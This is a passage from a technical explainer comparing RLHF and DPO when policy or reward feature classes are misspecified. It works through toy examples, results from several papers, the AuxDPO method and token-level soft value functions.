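The RLHF ratio is 27 whenever the reward model recovers the true reward. DPO would also reach 27 if about 59% of the comparisons involving A were with C. But calculating that share requires knowing the true reward, which the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

### Two good responses that pull in opposite directions

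Shi and colleagues' example for Proposition 3 produces a much larger gap. There are three responses, which we call P, Q and R. P and Q have a true reward of 1, and R has a reward of 0. The feature vector of R lies halfway between those of P and Q, and the reference policy is uniform. Every policy in the class then gives P, Q and R probabilities proportional to

e^t, e^(−t) and 1

for some number t. The policy can make P more likely than R only by making Q less likely than R, and by the same factor. The optimal policy at β = 0.1 would split its probability almost evenly between P and Q, for a regularized value of 0.959, but the class doesn't contain it.

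DPO stays at the uniform policy if people compare all three pairs equally often. Comparisons of P with R push t up, comparisons of Q with R push it down by the same amount, and people are evenly split between P and Q, which favors t = 0. This would hold for every β and however much better P and Q were than R. The uniform policy gives R a third of the probability, so its value is 2/3.

RLHF does better by almost never producing one of the good responses. At β = 0.1, the best policies in the class have t near 10 or −10. With t = 10, the policy produces P more than 99.99% of the time, and its value is about 0.890.

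The weights in the two gradients explain the disagreement. At t = 10, the implicit rewards relative to R are 1 for P, which is correct, and −1 for Q, which is badly wrong. The mistake has little effect on the RLHF gradient because this policy produces Q only about twice in a billion responses. DPO counts every pair in the dataset equally, so it penalizes the policy for predicting that people pick P over Q 88% of the time when they are split evenly. The policy's average DPO loss is 0.918, compared with 0.693 for the uniform policy.

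Whether RLHF leaves the uniform policy depends on β. For small t, the probability of R is

1/(1 + e^t + e^(−t)) ≈ 1/3 − t²/9,

so R becomes less likely whichever way t moves. The expected reward rises by t²/9, and the KL divergence is about t²/3. The regularized value is therefore

2/3 + t²(1/9 − β/3),

up to smaller terms. Moving away from t = 0 raises the value whenever β is below 1/3. At β = 1/3 or above, the penalty outweighs the gain for every t, so the uniform policy is the best in the class and the two routes agree.

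In this example, an RLHF run that starts at the uniform policy also needs a small perturbation, because the gradient of the regularized value is zero there by symmetry, even though the uniform policy is a local minimum of the value for β below 1/3. The randomness of sampled responses would normally be enough to move the policy away from it.

Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't help DPO here. In Proposition 4, Shi and colleagues raise the rewards of P and Q to 12, set β = 1 and limit t to between −2 and 2. They then run online DPO with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to make DPO's gradient resemble RLHF's. In their numerical calculation, online DPO ends at the same uniform policy as ordinary DPO, with a regularized value of 8. RLHF moves t to one of its limits, where the regularized value is about 9.9.

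PILAF fails because win rates saturate. P beats R almost every time whether the reward gap is 12 or 6. If the policy starts to favor P, online DPO collects more comparisons of P with R, but the predicted win rate in each has only a small error left to correct. The even split between P and Q lowers t more than these comparisons raise it. In the earlier example where online DPO beat both routes, better data could correct the reward estimate. Here RLHF already has the right reward, and the policy class prevents DPO from representing it.

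Shi and colleagues also saw RLHF outperform DPO when they gave a language model a perfect reward but froze half of its layers.

### A reversed ranking

DPO can produce a policy that is worse than the reference policy it started from. Gopalan and colleagues' Proposition 3 uses the same policy class as the last example, with features of 1 for P, −1 for Q and 0 for R, but the true rewards are now 1 for P, 2 for Q and 0 for R. The reference policy is again uniform. Q has the highest reward, so θ should be negative.

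Suppose most comparisons are between P and R. People prefer P in 73% of these, and DPO can fit that preference only by raising θ, which makes Q less likely. Gopalan and colleagues calculate the effect of 5 comparisons of P with Q, 5 of Q with R and 50 of P with R. At the uniform policy, the 50 comparisons push θ up with a total force of 11.6, while the other ten push it down with a force of 4.2. With 10 comparisons of each pair, the upward force is 2.3 and the downward force is 8.4.

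The table below shows the resulting policies at β = 1. The last row is the best policy in the class, which RLHF returns when given the true reward.

| Policy | θ | P | Q | Expected reward | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly P with R | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
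| RLHF | −1.0 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

With the unbalanced data, DPO makes the best response the least likely of the three. The policy's expected reward falls below that of the reference, and its regularized value falls further because it includes a penalty for moving away from the reference.

Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not fix these failures, because the calculation already uses the average labels that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. It also assumes that the optimizer finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and Gopalan and colleagues use this to argue that good coverage of the responses isn't enough to make DPO find the best policy.

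RLHF can't lower the expected reward in this way if it uses the true reward and the reference policy belongs to the policy class. The reference has zero KL divergence from itself, so its regularized value equals its expected reward. The RLHF policy maximizes the regularized value over the class, so its regularized value is at least as high. Its expected reward therefore exceeds the reference's by at least β times its KL divergence from the reference.

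That guarantee depends on the reward model. With only 5 comparisons of P with Q, a real reward model might get their order wrong by chance. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would fix that mistake but not DPO's.

### When the mismatch does little harm

The examples so far have large reward gaps, small values of β or lopsided data. In the opposite conditions, the two projections nearly coincide.

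Start with DPO. The logistic function is almost straight near zero, with a slope of ¼, so for small reward gaps

σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr̂) ≈ ¼(Δr* − Δr̂).

Suppose also that each comparison uses two responses drawn independently from the reference policy. The share of comparisons that involve y and y′ is then proportional to π_ref(y)π_ref(y′), and the DPO condition becomes

Σ π_ref(y)π_ref(y′)·Δψ·(Δr* − Δr̂) = 0.

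In RLHF, the policy stays close to the reference when reward gaps are small relative to β. Replacing π_θ with π_ref in the weights of the RLHF gradient gives exactly the same condition.

This is the condition for a least-squares fit. Both methods regress the true reward on the policy features, weighting responses by their reference probabilities and allowing a separate intercept for each prompt. The solution is

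β(θ − θ₀) = C⁻¹c,

where C is the covariance matrix of ψ under the reference policy and c is the vector of covariances between ψ and the true reward, both calculated within each prompt and averaged over prompts. If C is singular, its pseudo-inverse gives one of the solutions.

In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the feature has variance 2/3 under the uniform reference and covariance −1/3 with the reward, so the least-squares value of the coefficient β(θ − θ₀) is −0.5. RLHF approaches this value as β grows. DPO with equal pair counts gives about −0.43 at every β, because its loss depends on θ only through β(θ − θ₀). DPO's value differs from −0.5 because the logistic function is curved, which matters when reward gaps are as large as 2. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the coefficient would be −0.050 for DPO and −0.053 for RLHF at β = 1, compared with a least-squares value of −0.05.

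Least squares also explains why RLHF and DPO agree at large β in the example where P and Q are equally good. The reward is uncorrelated with the feature, so the best local fit has a coefficient of zero and neither method changes the policy.

Drawing the pairs from the reference policy is equivalent to comparing every pair equally often only if the reference is uniform. With the same rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and β = 1, a reference with θ₀ = 2 produces P 87% of the time, R 12% and Q 2%, and its expected reward is 0.90.

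| Method | θ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, equal pair counts | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| DPO, pairs drawn from the reference | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| RLHF | 2.66 | 0.94 |

With equal counts of each pair, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction and reduces expected reward. It lowers θ because Q is the best response, but Q starts out so unlikely that lowering θ mostly moves probability from P to R, the worst response. RLHF avoids this because it weights each pair by the probability of producing it. When the pairs come from the reference policy, 87% of those with two different responses compare P with R, and DPO moves θ in the same direction as RLHF.

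So developers who suspect that their policy class is too small have a reason to collect comparisons from the reference model. This helps most when training doesn't move the policy far, because the reference's probabilities are no longer the right weights once it does. Proposition 4 shows that updating the weights during training doesn't always help.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues use the least-squares result to design AuxDPO, which keeps DPO's single training stage but aims to reach the RLHF policy. It gives the implicit reward extra degrees of freedom during training, so the policy alone no longer has to fit every comparison.

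The method starts from RLHF's behavior at large β. Near the reference, the expected reward is roughly linear in θ and the KL divergence is roughly quadratic. Maximizing one minus β times the other gives

θ* = θ₀ + F†Ar*/β,

where r* lists the true reward of every response and F† is the pseudo-inverse of F. For a log-linear policy, F is the covariance matrix C and Ar* is the vector c, so this is the least-squares solution again. Gopalan and colleagues also derive it for neural networks, where the gradient of log π_θ(y|x) at the reference takes the place of the features. They point out that it has the form of a natural gradient step.

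The true reward affects this formula only through Ar*. Adding any δ in the null space of A (any δ with Aδ = 0) to the reward changes some of the predicted preferences but not the RLHF policy. For a log-linear policy, δ is in the null space if it is uncorrelated with every policy feature under the reference policy.

Ordinary DPO is misspecified because the policy can't produce the part of the reward that lies in the null space. AuxDPO adds that part explicitly. It replaces the implicit reward in the DPO loss with

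β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + δ(x,y),

and fits θ and δ together, subject to Aδ = 0. After training, developers throw δ away and keep the policy.

In the two-question example with the policy feature (0, 1, 1), this works as follows:

1. Adding the same number to every δ changes nothing, so set δ to 0 for A. The constraint then requires the values for B and C to be equal and opposite. Call them −u and u.
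2. C beats B 75% of the time, so the gap between them should be ln 3. The policy gives B and C the same implicit reward, so δ has to supply the whole gap, which means 2u = ln 3.
3. B also beats A 75% of the time, so 0.5θ − u should equal ln 3. With u = ½ ln 3, this gives 0.5θ = 1.5 ln 3, or θ = ln 27.

The policy is (1, 27, 27)/55, the same as for RLHF. The comparisons between B and C, which DPO could not use, determine u, and u corrects the estimate of θ. The method needs the constraint because without it δ could explain all the comparisons by itself and θ could be anything.

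AuxDPO also fixes the reversed ranking. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are the sum of −0.5 × (1, −1, 0), which the policy can produce, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which lies in the null space. AuxDPO therefore finds a coefficient of −0.5 for any pair counts, as long as the comparisons determine the true reward. In Gopalan and colleagues' experiments at β = 1, AuxDPO had an expected reward of 1.20 with both the unbalanced and the equal counts, while DPO had 0.90 with the unbalanced counts and 1.17 with the equal counts. IPO, which fits a fixed target gap by least squares, also fell below the reference on the unbalanced data, with 0.97. DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO that penalizes making the preferred response less likely, fell below the reference on that data too.

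### AuxDPO away from large β

Gopalan and colleagues state in Proposition 9 that AuxDPO finds the RLHF policy up to a small error if β is large enough. At smaller β, the least-squares formula no longer describes the best policy in the class, but AuxDPO still targets the policy given by that formula. The table shows the RLHF coefficient β(θ − θ₀) for the example with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and a uniform reference policy. The AuxDPO coefficient is −0.50 in every row.

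| β | RLHF coefficient |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.53 |
| 2 | −0.67 |
| 1 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.87 |
| 0.1 | −2.00 |

RLHF moves twice as far even at β = 1, where Gopalan and colleagues' results match AuxDPO's theoretical target. At that setting, AuxDPO reaches a regularized value of 1.12, compared with 1.11 for DPO with equal counts and 1.15 for the best policy. In this example, AuxDPO mostly helps by protecting against unbalanced data.

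At small β, the RLHF policy produces Q almost exclusively. Its coefficient then depends mainly on getting Q's reward right relative to R, which requires a value of −2, and the resulting error for P has little effect. AuxDPO still weights the responses as the reference policy does.

The gap is larger when P and Q are equally good. The rewards (1, 1, 0) are uncorrelated with the policy feature, so the whole reward lies in the null space. AuxDPO assigns all of it to δ and leaves the policy uniform, as DPO does. The uniform policy is correct when β is at least 1/3, but at β = 0.1 both methods get 0.667 when 0.890 is possible.

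Whether β is large depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying the rewards and β by the same number leaves the RLHF policy unchanged. The approximation holds only when reward gaps are small compared with β. With β = 0.1, a common setting, if people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the reward gap between them is already ten times β.

### AuxDPO on language models

A language model has too many possible responses to store an offset δ for each one. Gopalan and colleagues instead use one offset for each response in the dataset, so n comparisons add 2n trainable parameters. They estimate Aδ by multiplying each offset by the gradient of the reference model's log-probability for that response, then averaging the products.

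If training adjusts only a small number of parameters, the method can enforce the constraint exactly by calculating a basis for the null space. For full models, it adds a penalty on the squared length of Aδ, computed separately for each batch. It also caps the size of the offsets and adds a weak term that keeps them from shrinking to zero.

That last term points to a weakness in the theory for large models. The policies in the earlier examples have fewer parameters than there are responses, so the null space is large. The 8-billion-parameter model that Gopalan and colleagues trained has far more parameters than there are responses in the dataset, so the gradients of the different responses are likely to be linearly independent. If they are, the estimated constraint can hold exactly only when each response's total offset is zero, which would make the corrective reward vanish. In practice the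 penalty is soft and the offsets stay above zero, but the proof doesn't cover this version of the method.

The experiments still show a clear improvement over DPO. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on preference data and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. One set of runs used preferences made from MMLU-Pro, with the correct answer as the preferred response, and the other used the more general UltraFeedback dataset.

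| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

They also tested three models on MMLU-Pro and RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, measuring how often each model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. It was the best of the four methods in every combination except one with Llama 3.2 1B, in which IPO did better.

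If misspecification causes DPO's problems, AuxDPO should help most when training can change only a small part of the model. Gopalan and colleagues tested this by freezing different numbers of layers, with 20 random seeds for each setting. They report that AuxDPO had a significant advantage when they trained only the last block of the network, or only a small adapter inside it. However, for the 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

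None of these language-model comparisons includes a policy trained with two-stage RLHF. They show that the offsets improve on DPO, but not that the offsets bring the policy closer to the one RLHF would produce. The offsets may help for another reason, such as letting the model fit noisy labels without changing the policy.

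## When the reward features are too few, or fewer than the policy features

DPO is at a disadvantage when the policy class is too small, because RLHF can still search that class for the policy with the highest regularized value. In the opposite mismatch, the policy features ψ can produce every reward that the reward features φ can, and more.

RLHF doesn't use the extra policies. Its first stage fits a reward ω̂ᵀφ, and its second stage returns the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(ω̂ᵀφ/β). DPO would return the same policy if its class contained only exponential tilts of the reference with features φ. Comparing RLHF with DPO therefore amounts to comparing DPO with few features to DPO with many. As in any regression, leaving out a feature that matters causes an error that more data won't remove, which favors DPO. Including a feature that doesn't matter adds noise, which favors RLHF.

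### Reward features that miss part of the reward

Take the two-question example again, with β = 0.5, a uniform reference and true rewards of 0, ln 3 and 2 ln 3 for A, B and C. People compare A with B and B with C, and prefer the fuller answer 75% of the time. Suppose the reward feature records only whether a response answers anything, so its values for A, B and C are (0, 1, 1), and the policy can be any distribution over the three responses.

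The reward model now has the same limits that DPO had with the policy feature (0, 1, 1), so it fits ω̂ = ln 3. DPO can fit both gaps, so it finds the optimal policy.

| Method | Policy | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with reward feature (0, 1, 1) | (1, 9, 9)/19 | 1.443 |
| Best policy from any reward in that class | (1, 27, 27)/55 | 1.454 |
| DPO with unrestricted policies | (1, 9, 81)/91 | 1.706 |

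Comparing different pairs could raise RLHF's value to 1.454 at most. More labels don't reduce the rest of the loss, which comes from a reward that must give B and C the same score.

Proposition 5 of Shi and colleagues shows that, in the general case, if the policy class contains the optimal policy but the reward class does not contain the true reward, DPO with unlimited data reaches the optimum and RLHF can do no better. DPO's loss is lowest at the optimal policy because that policy's implicit reward equals the true reward, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

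Their example of a strict gap reuses the responses P, Q and R, whose true rewards are 1, 1 and 0. R's features are again halfway between those of P and Q, but here the features restrict only the reward, not the policy. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best linear reward is constant, so RLHF leaves the uniform reference unchanged at every β. At β = 0.1, RLHF's regularized value is 0.667 and DPO's is 0.959.

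Shi and colleagues also tested this case with GPT-2 Large. They trained the whole policy but only the last block and a linear head of the reward model, and DPO outperformed RLHF. However, they used online DPO, so new comparisons may account for part of the advantage.

They interpret a result from the original DPO paper the same way. In that experiment, DPO beat PPO when PPO used a reward model based on GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs. But DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true reward, so a weak reward model can't be the whole explanation.

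### What the error bounds show

Nika and colleagues put this contrast into error bounds. They write ε_app for the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the linear reward closest to the true one. Their Theorem 6.1 bounds RLHF's raw gap by

D + (a term of order Λ_R·√(d_R/n)) + 2ε_app,

where D is again the part of the gap that comes from the KL penalty. The last term doesn't shrink as n grows. It contains ε_app twice because a reward error can make the best policy look worse than it is and also make the chosen policy look better.

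For DPO, Theorem 6.2 replaces the constant with the smaller of 2ε_app and a term of order

β·KL(π_θ* ‖ π*),

where π* is the optimal policy and π_θ* is its best log-linear approximation. Nika and colleagues suggest setting β to order 1/√n. If the KL divergence stays bounded, this term then vanishes as n grows, and so does DPO's estimation error, d_P/(βn). They conclude that DPO can avoid the constant error because it bypasses the reward.

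The section containing the theorem assumes that the optimal policy is log-linear, which makes the adjustment to β unnecessary. In that case π_θ* = π*, the KL divergence is zero, and DPO has no additional error at any fixed β, in agreement with Proposition 5. The theorem also invokes the conditions of Lemma 4.1, including that the true reward is linear in φ. That contradicts the section's premise, so the theorem makes sense only if it uses just the lemma's condition on the features.

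The proof in the appendix drops the assumption that the optimal policy is log-linear. The additional term then matters, but a small β need not remove it. By the equality from the earlier error analysis, β·KL(π_θ* ‖ π*) is the regularized gap of π_θ*. Suppose the policy feature is also (0, 1, 1), so that every policy in the class gives B and C equal probability:

| β | KL(π_θ* ‖ π*) | β times the KL divergence |
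|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 0.54 |

As β falls, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on C, while the best policy in the class still splits its probability between B and C. The KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to 1/β, so β times the divergence approaches ½ ln 3, about 0.55, instead of zero. The estimation error d_P/(βn) also grows as β falls.

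The example also has φ = ψ, which Theorem 6.2 allows. RLHF and DPO then return the same policy, so any constant error in RLHF is also in DPO. Skipping the reward model helps only if the policy features can express what the reward features miss.

The order notation also hides a factor equal to the number of responses times exp(2B), where B limits the length of the policy parameters. If the policy feature is the number of questions answered, the optimal parameter is (ln 3)/β. For a policy class that includes this parameter, the factor is at least 243 at β = 0.5 and more than 10¹⁹ at β = 0.05. With factors this large, the bound is not useful for deciding how small to make β.

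Theorem 6.1 also has a problem, because its proof reuses the estimation bound for a correct reward class, which assumes that the fitted reward approaches the closest linear reward as n grows. When the reward class is misspecified, the fitted reward instead approaches the one that best predicts the collected comparisons, which can be much worse than the closest linear reward.

For example, suppose three responses have true rewards of 0.1, 0 and 1, and the single reward feature has values 0, 0.1 and 1. A weight of 1 gives errors of at most 0.1, so the bound implies a regularized gap of at most 0.2 as the number of labels grows. If people compare only the first two responses, they slightly prefer the first, but the feature is larger for the second, so fitting the reward lowers the weight. Nika and colleagues require rewards between 0 and 1, so the weight stops at zero and RLHF returns the reference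 policy. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, that policy's regularized gap is 0.52, however many labels people provide.

So the lasting error of a poor reward class can exceed 2ε_app. The 2ε_app branch of the DPO bound relies on the same step.

### Policy features that the reward doesn't need

Now suppose the small reward class is correct. The reward feature is the number of questions answered, (0, 1, 2), so the class can express the true rewards of 0, ln 3 and 2 ln 3. The policy is still unrestricted. With enough data, both routes converge to the optimal policy, but they respond differently to chance variation in the labels.

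In the earlier dataset, B beats A in 28 of 40 comparisons and C beats B in 32 of 40. We assume the true rate is 75% for both pairs. The reward model again pools the results and fits a gap of ln 3 = 1.10 to each. With an unrestricted policy, DPO fits the pairs separately and gets gaps of ln(28/12) = 0.85 and ln(32/8) = 1.39.

| Method | A | B | C | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with reward feature (0, 1, 2) | 0.011 | 0.099 | 0.890 | 1.706 |
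| DPO with unrestricted policies | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.931 | 1.701 |

These labels make RLHF look better than it would on average, because the two chance errors cancel exactly when RLHF pools them. If the fuller answer had won 28 times in both pairs, RLHF and DPO would have returned the same policy, with the same error. Under the quadratic approximation, the average loss over many datasets of this size is about 0.009 for RLHF and 0.014 for DPO. Both losses are inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so with 4,000 comparisons of each pair they would be about a hundredth as large.

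RLHF's advantage also depends on the two true gaps being equal. If they were 0.85 and 1.39, DPO's extra parameter would fit a real difference. With unlimited data, RLHF would still have a loss of about 0.006, while DPO's loss would go to zero.

Swamy and colleagues propose that something similar explains why two-stage training often beats DPO in practice. They argue that for many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than producing one, so a reward model can learn a simple function from relatively few comparisons. The second stage then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO has to search the whole policy class.

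Their Theorem 3.1 makes the second half of this argument precise, for the case with no reference policy and β = 1. Take any subset of the reward class, called the simple rewards. RLHF chooses the simple reward that best fits the comparisons and then optimizes the policy for it. The theorem compares this with fitting a policy directly to the comparisons, but only from among the policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The two procedures give the same policy under two conditions:

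1. The policy class contains the optimal policy for the fitted reward.
2. The reward implied by the directly fitted policy is itself one of the simple rewards.

The proof is by contradiction. If the directly fitted policy explained the comparisons better than RLHF's policy, its reward would be a simple reward with a higher likelihood than the one RLHF fits. This is impossible because RLHF fits the simple reward with the highest likelihood.

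In the two-question example, the simple rewards are the multiples of (0, 1, 2), and their optimal policies have probabilities proportional to 1, k and k² for some k. For linear rewards, the second condition needs to hold only up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. RLHF is then equivalent to DPO restricted to these policies.

Swamy and colleagues write that it is unclear how to enforce such a restriction without first training a reward model. When the features are known, developers can easily enforce it by giving the policy the same features as the reward. DPO then pools the labels too. The benefit therefore comes from the smaller class, and training in two stages is just one way to get it.

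Developers who use neural networks aren't given the simple class. Swamy and colleagues use the same architecture for the reward model and the policy, so they have to assume that training favors simple functions. The theorem takes the simple class as given and doesn't show that training finds it.

They tested the idea on summaries of forum posts, using Pythia language models. They used the same comparisons to train a policy with DPO and to train a reward model. For the second stage of RLHF, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from a policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO again on the best and worst. This normally improved the policy, even though it used no new human labels.

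Several results fit the hypothesis:

- When choosing the best of several sampled summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size. This suggests that judging these summaries doesn't need a large model.
- When summaries had only two words, so that writing one was about as simple as judging it, the second stage raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
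- When the score was the word overlap with a particular reference summary, the second stage didn't help. Judging by that score requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can simply write it out.

A fourth test is harder to interpret. The hypothesis predicts that the advantage of two-stage training should disappear with unlimited data, as the disadvantage of spare features does in the example. But when Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data, the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10–12 points. They suggest that the reward models may have become more complex as the data grew while remaining simpler than the matching policies, and that the available dataset may be far too small for the gap to close. Both explanations are possible, but they are hard to check without a way to measure the complexity of a trained network.

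### When both classes are wrong

If the reward class misses the true reward and the policy class misses the optimal policy, neither route has a general advantage unless their reward classes match. Shi and colleagues prove this with four constructions, two for each direction of mismatch. Proposition 8 covers reward classes smaller than DPO's implicit reward class, and Proposition 9 covers larger ones. All four use P, Q and R with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and a uniform reference. Here are the regularized values at β = 0.1:

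| Proposition | Reward class | Policy class | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Linear | Every policy except the optimum | 0.667 | close to 0.959 |
| 8 | One fixed reward | Log-linear | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| 9 | Implicit rewards plus (2, 2, 0) | Log-linear | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| 9 | Implicit rewards plus (2, 2, 0) | Log-linear, with P at least e²⁰ times as likely as Q | 0.890139 | 0.890143 |

The first row is the Proposition 5 example with one policy removed, so DPO wins for the same reason. In the third row, RLHF has access to a reward that is twice as large as it should be but ranks the responses correctly. This reward fits the comparisons better than any linear reward, and RLHF's second stage uses it to find a nearly ideal policy within the class.

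DPO beats RLHF in the last row, but by less than five millionths. The exaggerated reward makes RLHF favor P over Q even more strongly than the class requires, which slightly increases the KL penalty.

The second row needs the most care, because it seems to show that RLHF can win with a poor reward class. That class contains only one function, which gives P a reward of 0.1, Q −0.1 and R 0. RLHF would choose this function whatever people said, so it learns nothing from the comparisons. The function also wrongly ranks Q, one of the two good responses, below R, and its average preference loss is 0.696, higher than the 0.693 for a constant reward.

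The resulting policy gives P, Q and R probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. It scores well because, as before, any move away from the uniform policy in this class makes R less likely, and R happens to be the bad response. If P were the bad response, the same fixed reward would lead to a score of 0.308. Averaged over the three choices of bad response, the score is 0.640, below the 0.667 that the reference policy scores without training. Even with R as the bad response, the policy's value would fall to 0.622 at β = 0.5. So RLHF wins here by luck, which gives no reason to expect two-stage training to handle bad rewards better.

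Shi and colleagues conclude that the methods differ because they learn rewards of different quality. The fixed reward shows that this quality can't be measured only by how well a reward predicts people's choices. In an appendix, they derive a better criterion for reward classes no larger than DPO's implicit reward class. Small changes to the reward improve the final policy when they reduce the squared error in reward differences, with pairs weighted as in the RLHF gradient described earlier. Maximum likelihood weights pairs as the DPO gradient does, so it can use a limited reward class to fit pairs that hardly affect the policy.

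DPO did better than RLHF in their experiment with both the policy and the reward model restricted. They froze half of the policy's layers and used the weak reward model described earlier, and they attribute RLHF's worse result to that reward model. Based on the propositions, a stronger reward model might have reversed the result.

Feature lists can also be the same length without either one containing the other. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, simulated such a case with two reward features and two policy features. Each prompt is a number s between 0 and 1, each response is a number a from 0 to 3, and the reward features are

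((a + 1)·cos(πs), sin(πs)/(a + 1)).

The true reward is linear in these features, with weights 1 and 2. In one set of runs, the policy uses the same features. In the other, the sine and cosine trade places in the policy features, while the reward features stay correct. The simulation therefore isolates the effect of unsuitable policy features. Li and colleagues trained on 20 comparisons with β = 0.01 and a uniform reference, and measured how far the expected reward fell short of the best possible:

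| Method | Same features | Different features |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.087 | 0.487 |
| RLHF | 0.069 | 0.283 |
| RLHF with 200 unlabeled prompts | 0.065 | 0.269 |

With shared features, DPO and RLHF would produce the same policy if both were optimized exactly. The reward models got only 60–80% of their training comparisons right, so the data weren't separable and a finite best fit existed. The 0.018 difference between DPO and RLHF therefore probably comes from incomplete optimization. At β = 0.01, the policy parameters have to be 100 times as large as the reward weights. Li and colleagues used the AdaGrad optimizer with a step size of 0.1. At that setting, moving a parameter by 100 takes about 250,000 steps, even if its gradient never shrinks.

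Changing the policy features increased the difference to 0.204. Under the true reward, the best response is always 0 or 3, depending on the prompt. The new features can favor 3 for small s and 0 for large s, but in between they tend to favor responses 1 and 2, which are never best, so both methods did worse. RLHF lost less, which fits the fact that it searches for the best policy in the class, although slow optimization may also explain part of this difference.

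## Why language models do not share features across the two routes

Developers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same pretrained language model, but the two routes still end up with different features. The two models use the network's output in different ways, and training changes the network differently for each. The routes therefore need not produce the same policy.

### One network, two heads

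Write h(x,y) for the vector that the network computes from prompt x and response y. A reward model takes a weighted sum of this one vector:

r(x,y) = uᵀh(x,y).

A language model uses the network once for every token. At position k, the input is the prompt and the earlier tokens, y_<k. Each token v in the vocabulary has its own weight vector U_v, and its probability of coming next is proportional to exp(U_vᵀh(x,y_<k)). The log-probability of the whole response is a sum over positions:

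log π(y|x) = Σ_k [U_(y_k)ᵀh(x,y_<k) − log Σ_v exp(U_vᵀh(x,y_<k))].

Even if developers freeze the network, the first term and the reward have different features. For each token in the vocabulary, the first term's features are the sum of the network's vectors at the positions where that token comes next. If each vector has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the reward model's head has 2,048 weights and the language model's head has about 102 million.

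The second term causes a separate problem. A log-linear policy has one normalizer per prompt, which cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. A language model has one for every prefix. The first depends only on the prompt, but the rest also depend on the response's earlier tokens, so they usually differ between two responses and don't cancel.

### A two-token example

Suppose every response consists of two tokens, each 0 or 1. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1. The reward is ln 3 for (0,0) and zero for the other three responses, so people pick (0,0) over any other response 75% of the time.

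The optimal policy multiplies the probability of (0,0) by 3 and renormalizes, which gives (0,0) a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The first token is therefore 0 with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Yet the first token has no weight of its own in the reward, since a 0 followed by a 1 receives no more reward than a 1 followed by anything.

To see why this matters, give both routes the same single feature, which is 1 for (0,0) and 0 otherwise. The reward model can then fit the true reward exactly, with a weight of ln 3. The language model uses the feature, with weight θ, to choose each token. The feature is zero until both tokens are in place, so the first token stays random, and only the second token after a 0 can change. If people compare all pairs equally often, the results are:

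| Method | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| RLHF, one-weight language model | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DPO, one-weight language model | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A log-linear policy over whole responses would have reached the first row by either route. The language model can't reach it, and the two routes give different results. At θ = ln 3, the second-token normalizer is 3 + 1 = 4 after a 0 and 1 + 1 = 2 after a 1. That makes (0,1) half as likely as (1,0), although people like them equally. DPO lowers θ to reduce this error, which worsens the fit for (0,0).

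A second feature, which is 1 when the first token is 0, repairs the policy. With a weight of ln 2 on this feature, the first token is 0 with probability 2/3, and the language model matches the optimum. If the reward model gets the second feature too, both routes can fit the same set of rewards, so they return the same policy again. But the change of variables is now curved. Policy weights θ₁ on the first token and θ₂ on the pair correspond to reward weights

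ω₁ = θ₁ − ln((exp(θ₂) + 1)/2) and ω₂ = θ₂.

The true reward weights are (0, ln 3) and the optimal policy weights are (ln 2, ln 3).

This agreement requires first-token features that can reproduce the log-normalizer of the second token. For longer responses, the features at each position would have to do the same for everything that follows, and a language model with limited features is not guaranteed to meet that condition.

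### The soft value function

The extra weight of ln 2 reflects what the first token makes possible later. To derive it, sum the optimal policy over the second token b:

π*(a) = Σ_b π_ref(a)·π_ref(b|a)·exp(r(a,b)/β)/Z = π_ref(a)·exp(v(a)/β)/Z,

where

v(a) = β log E[exp(r(a,b)/β)],

and the average is over second tokens that the reference policy would choose after a. The function v is the soft value function. Dividing π*(a,b) by π*(a) gives the rule for the second token:

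π*(b|a) = π_ref(b|a)·exp((r(a,b) − v(a))/β).

In the example, v(0) = ln((3 + 1)/2) = ln 2 and v(1) = ln 1 = 0, so the policy starts with 0 twice as often as with 1.

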